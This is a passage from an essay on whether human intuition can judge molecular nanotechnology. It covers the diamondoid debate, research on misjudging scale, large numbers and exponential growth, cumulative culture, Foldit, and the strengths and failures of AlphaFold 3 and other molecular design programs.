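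Some of the newest molecular machines do not clearly fit either camp. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed proteins that assemble themselves into an axle inside a ring. The parts look like mechanical engineering, but they are proteins that work in water, and only random motion turns them. A similar mixture exists in nature. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* finds no sign of Drexler's vision three decades after *Nanosystems*, but says the motor of a bacterium's tail brings to mind his precisely engineered rotors.

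Work on mechanosynthesis continues on a small scale. In a 2025 preprint, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies described fixing specially made molecules to a silicon surface and using them to pull hydrogen atoms off the tip of a microscope. This helps with an old problem, which is that experimenters rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of their tip. Nobody appears to have made a gear or a bearing this way.

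### The "diamondoid bacteria" debate

Yudkowsky started a later round of the dispute by suggesting that a hostile AI could kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air. In 2023 a computational physicist searched the scientific literature for the phrase and found that nobody used it. The physicist then investigated the real research behind it, done mostly by the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle had led since the early 2000s.

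Nearly everyone in the collaboration was a theorist, and its published papers were all calculations or simulations. After about 2013 there was hardly any work on building diamond this way. The physicist still regarded the project as honest research that had not worked out, and did not rule out a revival.

Another online critic of tiny self-copying machines argued that any such machine would need flexible enzymes, and water for them to work in, so its designers would end up reinventing the cell. A reader replied that the critic had not addressed the calculations in *Nanosystems*, and that a machine that positions molecules does not need enzymes to select them. Smalley and Drexler had exchanged much the same arguments twenty years earlier. Other readers thought the dispute hardly mattered to the danger from AI, since an engineered plague would not require machines made of diamond.

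The most informative evidence in the investigation came from Moriarty, who led the collaboration's only experimental team. In 2004 he had criticised the plan to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond and said that even this basic reaction was nearly impossible in practice, but he agreed to work on it anyway. His group began in 2008, and after ten months it had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface.

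The difficulty was repairing the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms at its point. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon, where their experiments in mechanical chemistry went much better.

No one would have expected this obstacle from Smalley's argument about fingers or Jones's argument about the grain of the nanoscale. Moriarty came closest to foreseeing it, since by 2004 he had already lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck to the tip and would not come off.

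## Very large numbers, rapid growth and many interacting parts

A person with perfect intuition about heat and stickiness could still misjudge a molecular factory, because it would contain an enormous number of parts, some proposed versions would copy themselves, and a change to one part could affect many others. These difficulties are unrelated to the physics of small things and also arise in finance, epidemics and school science, so psychologists can measure how well people cope with them.

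### Sizes from atoms to planets

Tretter, Jones and Minogue (2006), in *Accuracy of scale conceptions in science*, questioned 205 school students and ten doctoral students about sizes from a nanometre to a billion metres. Accuracy declined smoothly as large things got larger, but fell abruptly at about the point where small things become invisible to the naked eye.

*Learning About Spatial and Temporal Scale* (Cheek, LaDue and Shipley, 2017), a review of 42 studies, reports that people usually overestimate the size of small things and underestimate the size of large ones. They also treat things at either extreme as more alike in size than they are. Even some high school students put a pencil and the nucleus of an atom in the same size group, although the pencil is more than ten trillion times longer. Such mistakes matter in nanotechnology because a bacterium and a protein are both "tiny",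 but heat and drag affect them very differently.

People judge relative sizes better than absolute ones. Tretter (2004), in *Conceptions of Scale and Scaling*, found this in every age group and among the experts studied. But a person's relative and absolute judgements can contradict each other. Loretan, Delaval and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of Size and Scale and Order-of-Magnitude Reasoning in Secondary Science*, describe students who said that a red blood cell was a million times smaller than a pinhead one millimetre wide, and also that it was a tenth of a millimetre wide. The first answer implies a width of one nanometre and the second a width of 100,000 nanometres, while the true width is about 7,000 nanometres.

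Loretan and colleagues also cite a survey of first-year chemistry students who had just finished a general course. When asked how many carbon atoms would fit in a line across a printed full stop, 75 percent chose a number they had learned in chemistry, 6 × 10²³, which is the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. The right answer is a few million. A line of 6 × 10²³ carbon atoms, spaced as they are in diamond, would be about 600 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

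These mistakes seem to come more from a lack of practice than from an evolved limit. Cheek and colleagues report that people who work at the nanoscale are not especially good at judging astronomical sizes, so their learning seems to apply mainly to the sizes they work with. In one small study, visually impaired teenagers judged extreme sizes better than sighted students had in other studies. The researchers suspected that pictures do not help sighted students much, because a picture of a virus usually gives no indication of its size.

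The experts in Tretter's research jumped to a separate "scale-world" with its own units, rather than shrinking a familiar picture step by step, and used mathematics to connect it to the everyday one. Kinesin's step is 8 nanometres long and its head is about 5 nanometres wide, which are easy numbers to compare. An engineer can therefore reason about nanometres without being able to picture one, as Nordmann accepts.

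A rough calculation can give the size of a molecule. Loretan and colleagues give the example of Benjamin Franklin, who poured a teaspoon of oil onto a pond and saw it spread over about half an acre before it stopped. A teaspoon holds about 5 cubic centimetres and half an acre is about 2,000 square metres. Dividing the volume by the area gives a film 2.5 nanometres thick, about the length of an oil molecule.

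Loretan and colleagues tested whether schools can teach this kind of estimation. One group of high school students studied worked examples, in which each step of a solution is written out, while another group with the same teacher and lesson plan did conventional exercises. The first group learned more and applied the method better to new problems. Students who knew little beforehand benefited about as much as the others. But lessons do not always work, and Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues warn in *Using Relational Reasoning to Learn About Scientific Phenomena at Unfamiliar Scales* that analogies can mislead students.

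### Where a million belongs on the line

Many people also misjudge large numbers that do not measure anything. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to mark numbers on a line that ran from one thousand to one billion. If the line were a metre long, one million would be a millimetre from the left-hand end. About half of the adults spaced the numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put one million close to the middle, where 500 million belongs.

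These participants spaced numbers evenly on each side of their misplaced million and seemed to treat "thousand, million, billion" as equal steps, like "one, two, three". According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about 35 percent of the people in the study did this. This group also tended to be too optimistic about political measures that would have had little effect, so the mistake may influence practical decisions.

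Number words such as "million" and "billion" affect even people who estimate large numbers accurately. In *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2016) found that the answers of most or all participants had breaks near the boundaries between thousands, millions and billions. Inaccurate participants pulled their answers towards the middle of each category, while accurate ones exaggerated the differences within it.

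*Numerical Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that infants can tell two quantities apart when one is twice the other but struggle when the ratio is two to three, and that this ability becomes more precise with age and schooling. A billion is a thousand times a million, a far larger ratio than an infant needs. Adults who put a million halfway to a billion therefore probably do so because of the words, which are equally short and follow one another like numbers in a count.

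Practice improves these judgements somewhat. Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, had students draw ten timelines, each a metre long. The first covered the student's own life and the last covered the history of the Earth. On every new line, the students marked where each earlier one would fit. For example, recorded history fills its own line but takes up less than a millimetre of the next, which covers six million years of human evolution. Some students did a similar exercise with distances in space.

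Students who did both exercises later placed dates, distances and numbers more accurately than students who had only put the same facts in order, but they did no better on multiple-choice questions about the subjects. Across all groups, students who had just read a number still misplaced it by an average of 15 percent of the line's length when the line covered billions, and 11 percent when it covered hundreds of millions. A designer would therefore be unwise to judge such proportions by eye, even after training, when dividing the numbers takes a few seconds.

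Scientific notation makes large numbers easier to divide but can hide the size of the result. 10⁹ is a thousand times 10⁶, but the two look similar on the page. Logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, can confuse people in a similar way. Cheek and colleagues describe engineering students who could draw such a scale but considered it a distortion of the real one.

### A machine that copies itself

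Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, while linear growth adds the same amount. People tend to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become because they partly or wholly ignore the growth of what has already been added. This tendency is called exponential growth bias.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) that people tend to underestimate such growth. In one problem, people were given a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years and had to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who kept adding the last increase, 93, would reach only 613. In some of the tasks, two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential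 growth beforehand nor everyday experience with things that grow improved their estimates.

People make the same mistake when money is at stake. For *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and estimated that about a third of them ignored compounding completely. A simple lesson using graphs did not help.

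In his first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, and so builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The two machines then build two more, and the four build another four. The table compares this doubling with the straight-line guess that the number rises by one every 1,000 seconds. The masses are calculated as if every atom were carbon.

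| Time | Doublings | Straight-line guess | Actual number | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 3 | 4 | 8 | Far too small to see |
| 5 h 33 min | 20 | 21 | 1 million | 0.00002 mg |
| 8 h 20 min | 30 | 31 | 1.1 billion | 0.02 mg |
| 10 hours | 36 | 37 | 69 billion | 1.4 mg |
| 20 hours | 72 | 73 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 94 tonnes |

After ten hours, the 69 billion machines would together weigh about as much as a large grain of sand. Someone who looked into the container to judge the danger would see very little, but after another ten hours of doubling, the machines would weigh 94 tonnes.

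The arithmetic is easy. Ten doublings multiply a number by about 1,000, so thirty multiply it by about a billion. Six more multiply the result by 64, for a total factor of about 64 billion. Anyone who knows this shortcut can check Drexler's figure in their head.

The arithmetic does not show how long the doubling can continue. Drexler pointed out that the machines would run out of raw material. Bacteria can double every twenty minutes in good conditions, but in a flask they soon use up their food. A person who has learned to avoid exponential growth bias may make the opposite mistake and extend the curve too far. Predicting when growth will slow requires facts about materials, energy and heat, just as forecasts of AI depend on how long current trends can last.

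Pandemic research suggests that wording greatly affects how well people understand exponential growth. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele described a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26 percent a day. After 30 days there would be about a million cases, but if people reduced the growth to 9 percent a day, there would be only 13,000. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases this would prevent. They did better when the researchers said that cases doubled every three days instead of giving a percentage. When asked how much time the measures would gain, their median answer, about 50 days, was correct.

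Instruction also had some success in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020), where Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans who had been told how to avoid the bias judged the spread of the virus more accurately. The failure of instruction in 1975 therefore does not show that the bias is permanent. Foragers rarely saw anything keep doubling for long, which may explain why people have no natural feel for it. But people do much better when the question is worded differently, which a fixed limit on the mind would not easily explain.

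### Processes without a leader

In *Misconceived Causal Explanations for Emergent Processes* (2012), the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues argue that students misunderstand many scientific processes because they explain them as stories, in which a few agents cause events to happen in order, often for a purpose. This works well for the circulation of the blood, which the heart pumps around the body in stages, but badly for diffusion, the spreading of one substance through another, because no molecule directs the process and it has no stages.

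Suppose the left half of a glass of water contains 100 ink molecules and the right half contains 20, and each molecule has a one in ten chance of crossing the middle in the next second. On average, ten molecules go right and two go left, so the right half gains eight. The ink seems to flow to the right even though no molecule is more likely to go right than left. When both halves contain 60, about six molecules still cross in each direction every second, but the colour stops changing.

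Students often mistakenly say that ink spreads because it "wants" more room, or that it stops moving once it has spread evenly. Viewers who misread animations of kinesin may be making a similar mistake, looking for the part that causes the movement and overlooking the random motion around it.

Chi and her colleagues believe that students lack a general idea of how patterns arise from many independent interactions, and that teachers can supply it. In their experiment, students who learned this idea directly later learned more about diffusion. This result suggests a gap in education, but it does not rule out an inborn preference for stories about agents. Such a preference would have helped foragers, who had to keep track of animals and other people.

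Other researchers doubt that the division in people's minds is so sharp. In *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics* (2010), Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish criticised an earlier version of Chi's theory. They argued that beginners and experts both move between different ways of classifying the same thing, and often benefit from doing so. For example, physicists talk about heat "flowing" without believing that it is a liquid. If this view is right, students need to learn when a familiar story stops working, but don't have to give it up altogether.

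A simulation can help. A few lines of code will move thousands of dots at random and show the colour spreading. It helps most if viewers can follow a single dot as well as see all the dots together. Otherwise they see only the overall drift and may explain it the same way as before.

### Explanations that run out

People often do not notice that they cannot explain something. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants' ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and fell further when they had to answer a specific question about how a device worked.

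People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots more accurately. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, perhaps because people mistake what they can see for what they know. A drawing of a molecular gear could be especially misleading for this reason. It shows every atom and so seems complete, but it leaves out vibration, friction and the steps needed to build the gear.

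Expertise does not reliably protect against the illusion. Matthew Fisher and Keil reported in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) that people with more education judged their understanding of everyday topics quite accurately, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. Fisher and Keil think these people did not realise how much they had forgotten.

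Trying to write out an explanation exposes the illusion of understanding within a few minutes, so there is little reason to consider it a fixed limit. But people who feel they understand something have no obvious reason to write an explanation. A design team could address this by requiring a written account of how each part works before anyone votes on the design.

### How many variables people can combine

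Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Oil helps a large bearing to turn but would hinder one a few nanometres wide, so its effect depends on the bearing's size. If temperature changes how much that effect depends on size, three variables interact. The bearing's material might be a fourth.

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of interacting variables, using problems that were hard to break into smaller ones. Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that people can consider at most about four variables together.

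Of the weaknesses in this section, this one looks most like a built-in limit. The participants were academics and graduate students who had experience with such data, so unfamiliarity does not explain it well. The figure is also close to the four or five items that Bostrom says working memory can hold. The limit may reflect what a brain can do with its resources, as Sotala suggests for other human errors, so this evidence does not show that natural selection favoured it.

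People work around the limit by combining variables. Speed is distance divided by time, but a driver can think of it as a single quantity. Halford and his co-workers have pointed out that someone who thinks only about speed cannot see what happens if the distance doubles and the time triples without separating speed into distance and time again. Experts in any field have a large stock of such combinations, which is partly why they can handle problems that overwhelm a beginner.

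Paper and software let people examine more variables by handling a few at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A part with ten design variables has 45 pairs that might interact, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. A computer can check all of them, but the result may depend on ten variables at once. The user can then calculate with the result but not grasp it as a whole.

### The size of a design space

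A design space is the set of all possible designs of a certain kind. A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, which come in 20 standard types. A chain of 100 units, which is short for a protein, therefore has 20 × 20 × 20 and so on possible sequences, with 100 factors in all:

20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³⁰

The visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each had tested a trillion different sequences a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered about one sequence in 3 × 10²⁰. Here too the notation can mislead, because 80 is more than half of 130 but 10⁸⁰ is only 10⁻⁵⁰ of 10¹³⁰.

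No brain or computer could try every sequence, so this limit is not specific to humans. The number of sequences also does not show, by itself, that a good protein is hard to find. If each unit contributed separately to how well the protein worked, a designer could start with any sequence and test the 19 alternatives at each of the 100 positions, which takes 1,900 tests. Combining the best choice at each position would then give the best of all 1.3 × 10¹³⁰ sequences.

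Proteins are harder to design than this because their units interact. The chain folds and brings distant units into contact, so a change that helps in one sequence may do harm in another. Testing every pair of changes to a chain of 100 units would take about 1.8 million more experiments, and testing every set of three would take another 1.1 billion.

Laboratories can already test pairs of changes across a small protein. In *A Comprehensive Biophysical Description of Pairwise Epistasis throughout an Entire Protein Domain* (2014), Anders Olson, Nicholas Wu and Ren Sun measured nearly all of the 536,000 possible pairs of changes at 55 positions. A thousandfold speedup would help with sets of three changes, but a 100-unit protein has about 10^130 possible sequences, and the speedup would offset only three of those 130 powers of ten. Designers can save far more work by learning which units affect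 one another and which they can safely treat separately.

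## How people and machines learn to judge unfamiliar domains

The main reply to the claim that intuition may fail in unfamiliar technologies is that people can acquire good judgement through practice, or build tools and programs that supply it. For example, a protein designer who has tested hundreds of variants gets better at guessing which parts of a chain affect one another, although childhood experience doesn't prepare anyone for the task. The reply holds for many technologies, including some with parts only a few nanometres wide, but it is weakest at the start of a new technology, when there are few results to learn from.

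### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Nurses who care for very sick newborn babies can sometimes tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive. When researchers asked how they did it, the nurses could not say. The researchers then questioned them about particular babies and pieced together the signs they were using, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few of these signs were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so experience with adult patients would have been misleading.

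The nurses' skill is one of the cases that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

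A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where good players lose many hands but their skill pays off over time. Molecules are similar. Nobody can predict the next collision between a kinesin head and the water around it, but laboratories that pull on kinesin with the same force under the same conditions measure much the same average speed. Thermal noise therefore does not prevent people from learning good intuitions about molecules. Feedback is the harder condition to meet, and it depends on the stage a technology has reached. As a rough guide:

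| Stage | Wait for feedback | What people learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a proposal is possible | Decades, if it ever comes | The outcome of a single case |
| Simulating a design | Minutes to weeks | What happens under the simulation's assumptions |
| Testing the first samples | Days to months | How a few samples behave, if the equipment works |
| Mass production | Hours to weeks | How thousands of nearly identical items behave |
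| Finding long-term effects on health | Years | Effects that are hard to separate from other causes |

An expert may have excellent intuition about one part of a field and none about another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Experts often fail to notice where their skill ends, because their confidence depends more on the consistency of the evidence than on its quality. Smalley had decades of feedback about real chemical reactions, but neither he nor Drexler had any about molecular factories.

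People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patner was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and his predictions kept coming true. Simulations can mislead designers too. Jones complained that simulations of molecular machines held the mountings perfectly still. A designer who learned only from those simulations could become very confident about parts that wouldn't work on real mountings, which shake.

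### Chips with nanometre-sized features

Chip manufacturers have shown that people can master engineering at the nanoscale. Intel's first microprocessor went on sale in 1971 with 2,300 transistors and features about 10,000 nm wide. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the gates that switch transistors on and off in the best commercial chips are now less than a hundred atoms across.

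Engineers shrank chip features in small steps, typically by about 30 percent per generation. Seventeen such steps reduce 10,000 nm to 23 nm. They had close to ideal conditions for learning, because in every generation factories printed the same patterns many thousands of times, inspected them within hours and tested finished chips within weeks.

The engineers also had to deal with chance. The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from the previous generation of lasers, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons. A typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 20 photons to each square nanometre, or about 2,000 to a square 10 nm wide. The light-sensitive coating absorbs perhaps 400 of them. A random count that averages 400 typically varies by its square root,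 20, which is 5 percent. Among ten billion such squares, about 800 would absorb at least a quarter less light than the average.

Few people would expect light to fall so unevenly, since a lamp seems to light a page smoothly. Chip designers do not have to rely on intuition, because factories measure which shapes and spacings print reliably and turn the results into design rules. Software then checks every new chip design against those rules.

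Small failure rates also add up. Making an advanced chip can take a thousand steps. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of chips would survive all of them. At 99.99 percent, 90 percent would survive. However reliable each step may feel, a manufacturer discovers such differences by counting faulty chips.

Even these engineers' judgment can fail when they attempt too large a step. Intel planned to ship its "10 nm" generation around 2016 but did not produce it in volume until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, rather than the more usual doubling.

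Chip manufacture shows that people can engineer reliably at the nanoscale. It is weaker evidence about molecular manufacturing, because chips have no moving parts and their makers do not choose a position for each atom. Chipmakers could also sell each generation of chips and learn from it before starting the next, whereas nobody has yet found a similar series of products to sell on the way to a molecular factory.

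### Improvement without full understanding

No single engineer understands every step in a chip factory in detail. This is typical of cumulative culture, in which knowledge and technique grow over generations beyond what one person could invent. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) note that human culture is spread across many minds and that people generally cannot recreate it from scratch. They trace this partly to the mobile, sociable lives of hunter-gatherers. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see over 300.

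In 2019 Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it better. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights near the hub make a wheel easier to spin, while an off-centre arrangement can give it a faster start. The students worked in chains of five, and each student had five attempts and passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person.

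On their last attempt, the first students in the 14 chains had wheels that took about 29 seconds on average to cover the metre. The fifth students' wheels took about 25 seconds, close to the best possible time of about 23. The researchers also tested whether the students could tell which of two wheels would be faster. Scores on this test stayed at about 4.5 out of 10 along the chains.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote down a theory for the next one. Passing on theories made little difference to the wheels. Many of the theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited such a theory understood that factor better and the other worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels. A young field could have the same problem if its founders pass on a partly correct theory.

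*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* disputes the finding about understanding. It describes how another team repeated the experiment in Lyon. The original test had offered "no difference" as a third answer, although it was never correct. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those marks. The Lyon team wrote new tests without that option and found that understanding improved along with the wheels.

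In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report a third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg, in which the wheels again got faster. They argue that the experiment records what people do but cannot show how they think, and that copying others always involves some reasoning about causes. The students probably had some useful hunches, since the chains came close to the best speed after trying at most 25 of the 20,736 arrangements. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin similarly observes in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that learners do not tinker at random.

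In other experiments, paper aeroplanes and baskets improved as people passed their techniques along a chain. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review of research on cultural evolution, selectively copying successful solutions is enough to produce improvement, even if nobody accurately understands why they work. But people have to be able to see which solutions are successful. The students could do this with a timer, but nobody can test assemblers this way because none exist.

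*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses manioc, a root crop that people have processed for generations without knowing the reason for every step. A copied method works as long as conditions stay the same, but someone who has to adapt it often needs to know why it worked. Moriarty's group had this kind of difficulty when the usual way of repairing a microscope tip failed on diamond.

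### Games and virtual reality

Another way to learn about molecules is to turn their behaviour into something people can see and handle. The online game Foldit, which the University of Washington released in 2008, lets players pull and twist a protein on screen. The game estimates the energy of each shape and gives higher scores for lower energies, so players find out immediately whether a change has helped. Most players have little or no training in biochemistry.

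In 2010 Seth Cooper and his colleagues reported a test on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players' best predictions were better than those of Rosetta, a leading professional program, for five of the proteins, about as good for three and worse for two. The following year, researchers reported that players had taken about three weeks to model a monkey virus enzyme whose structure scientists had failed to determine for over a decade. The model was accurate enough for researchers to work out the structure from X-ray measurements.

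Designing a new protein was harder. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), by Brian Koepnick and colleagues, describes how the team repeatedly examined the highest-scoring designs and improved the game in response, because players who pursue a high score tend to find weaknesses in how it is calculated. The team then made 146 of the players' designs in bacteria, and 56 of them folded into stable proteins. The researchers worked out the detailed structures of four, which closely matched the players' designs.

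Virtual reality gives people a more direct experience of molecular motion. In 2018 Michael O'Connor, David Glowacki and colleagues asked participants to pull a methane molecule through a carbon nanotube, reverse the twist of a screw-shaped molecule and tie a knot in a short protein. A computer calculated the forces on the atoms as participants moved them. Participants finished these tasks faster in virtual reality than with a mouse or touchscreen, especially when the movement was hard to follow on a flat screen.

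Some users of the system said they could "feel" differences between molecules, even though the controllers did not push back. Rhoslyn Roebuck Williams and her colleagues explored this in 2020 and found that people were better at telling flexible molecules from stiffer ones when they could handle them than when they only watched. Similarly, people predict a ball's path better when they have to catch it than when they look at a diagram.

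These results suggest that people can learn some intuition about molecules fairly quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed inborn limit. However, they learn how a simulated molecule behaves. Foldit players learned something true about proteins because biochemists had spent decades comparing calculated energies with real structures.

### What AlphaFold 3 takes in and gives out

Some writers think machines will have the advantage because they can learn from molecules directly, without first learning about everyday objects. A program might develop a chemical equivalent of Yudkowsky's "codic cortex". There is good evidence that programs can outperform human judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts with formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and worse in eight, with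 no clear difference in the other 65.

Using such methods requires conditions much like those for learning intuition. According to Kahneman and Klein, the requirements for these methods include a reliable way to measure the outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing circumstances will make them obsolete.

Protein structure meets these conditions unusually well. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. It works roughly as follows:

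1. The user enters the sequence of units in each protein, DNA or RNA chain, and the chemical structure of any smaller molecules.
2. The program searches databases for related natural sequences. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across species, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape.
3. A neural network combines this information into a description of how each pair of units is related.
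4. A second network starts with a random cloud of atoms and adjusts their positions in many small steps until they form a structure.
5. The program gives the position of each atom, apart from hydrogen, and scores that estimate how reliable each part of the structure is.

AlphaFold 3 learned to predict molecular structures mainly from the Protein Data Bank, where experimenters have deposited more than 200,000 structures since 1971. In a standard test with small molecules attached to proteins, it placed about three quarters of the small molecules within 0.2 nm of their measured positions. About 4 percent of its predictions contained an error of handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It does not calculate the forces between atoms, and it usually predicts a still structure rather than a moving one.

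### Learned models of atomic forces

A different kind of program is closer to physics. A learned force model takes in the type and position of every atom and estimates the total energy, *E*. The force on atom *i* is then

**F**ᵢ = −∂*E*/∂**r**ᵢ

where **r**ᵢ is the atom's position. In other words, the force pushes each atom in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. A simulation moves the atoms slightly, calculates the forces again and repeats this about once for every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) of simulated time.

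These models learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are more accurate but much slower. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million such calculations that took six billion processor hours, or almost 700,000 years on a single processor.

Machine-learned models of the forces between atoms can work in situations outside their training data. Ilyes Batatia and his colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on data from inorganic crystals could simulate liquid water and many other materials. But Bowen Deng and his colleagues found in 2025 that three widely used models, including Batatia's, consistently underestimated forces at surfaces and around defects. The models' training data had come mostly from atoms close to their resting positions. A small number of extra calculations corrected much of the error.

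Someone designing machines to build diamond would depend on these situations, because the work happens at surfaces and involves partly formed bonds. Errors in the underlying quantum calculations would also carry over into the model, and designers may need an experiment to find them.

Simulations are also limited in how much time they can cover. Suppose a computer needs a hundredth of a second to calculate one femtosecond. At 200 steps a second, each step of kinesin lasts 5 thousandths of a second, or 5 × 10¹² femtoseconds, so the computer would need about 1,600 years to simulate one step. Researchers have shortcuts for slow processes like this, but they again need judgement to decide which details to leave out.

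### How often machine-made designs work

Designers can use structure predictors in reverse, to look for a protein that would have a desired shape or stick to a chosen target. A few years ago, researchers who designed proteins to attach to a target typically had to test thousands of candidates, and fewer than 1 percent of them worked. In 2025 several teams reported much higher rates:

- BindCraft, an open-source program by Martin Pacesa and colleagues, had success rates of 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target.
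- The company Chai Discovery reported that 16 percent of the antibodies that its Chai-2 model designed attached to their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and had at least one success for half of them.
- A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its partners tested the BoltzGen model on nine targets unlike any with a known bound structure. With 15 or fewer designs for each, they found strong binders for six.

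The developers of each program reported these figures themselves. The figure was lower in an open competition that the testing company Adaptyv Bio held in 2024. The company made 400 designs from many competitors, all for the same well-studied target, and 53 attached to it.

The Chai-2 results also suggest that the model's skill was uneven. If every design had an independent 16 percent chance of success, 97 percent of targets would have had at least one success among 20 designs. Only half of the targets did, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain targets. This looks like the fractionated expertise of human professionals, and it means that a high average success rate is a poor guide to how the model will perform on a new kind of target.

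Attaching to a target is fairly simple compared with the work of a molecular machine, which has to move, release its cargo and repeat this many times. Experimenters have measured far fewer examples of these processes than of folded shapes, so programs have less to learn from.

### Confident answers to impossible questions

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether structure predictors have learned the physics of binding. They altered an enzyme that holds the fuel molecule ATP in a pocket. In one version, they replaced the amino acids around the pocket with the smallest kind, which removed most of what holds the ATP in place. In another, they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids that left no room for the ATP.

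AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs tended to put the ATP in the pocket anyway, sometimes with overlapping atoms. They had apparently learned that ATP belongs in enzymes of this family, and they still put it there when the reason for doing so was gone. People who expect a ball to leave a curved tube on a curved path make a similar mistake, extending a familiar pattern to a case where its cause is absent.

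Confidence scores do not always reveal such errors. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues (2024) studied proteins that can switch between two different folds. AlphaFold's scores tended to count against structures that experiments had confirmed. The program captured the switch in only one of seven fold-switching proteins outside its training data, even after the researchers generated about 280,000 structures.

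These tests are deliberately harsh, and a predictor can be very useful without passing them, since most biologists use one on natural proteins rather than ones with a blocked pocket. A simple check for overlapping atoms would catch the worst predictions. The failures matter more for anyone designing something unlike anything in nature, because there are few examples to copy and the physics has to be right.

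Language models, which learn mainly from text, have different strengths. In 2025, Adrian Mirza and his colleagues described a test of over 2,700 chemistry questions. The best models scored higher on average than the best of the chemists who took part, but they still did poorly on some basic tasks. The models' stated confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. On a set of questions about chemical safety, GPT-4 stated higher confidence in the six answers it got wrong than in the one it got right.

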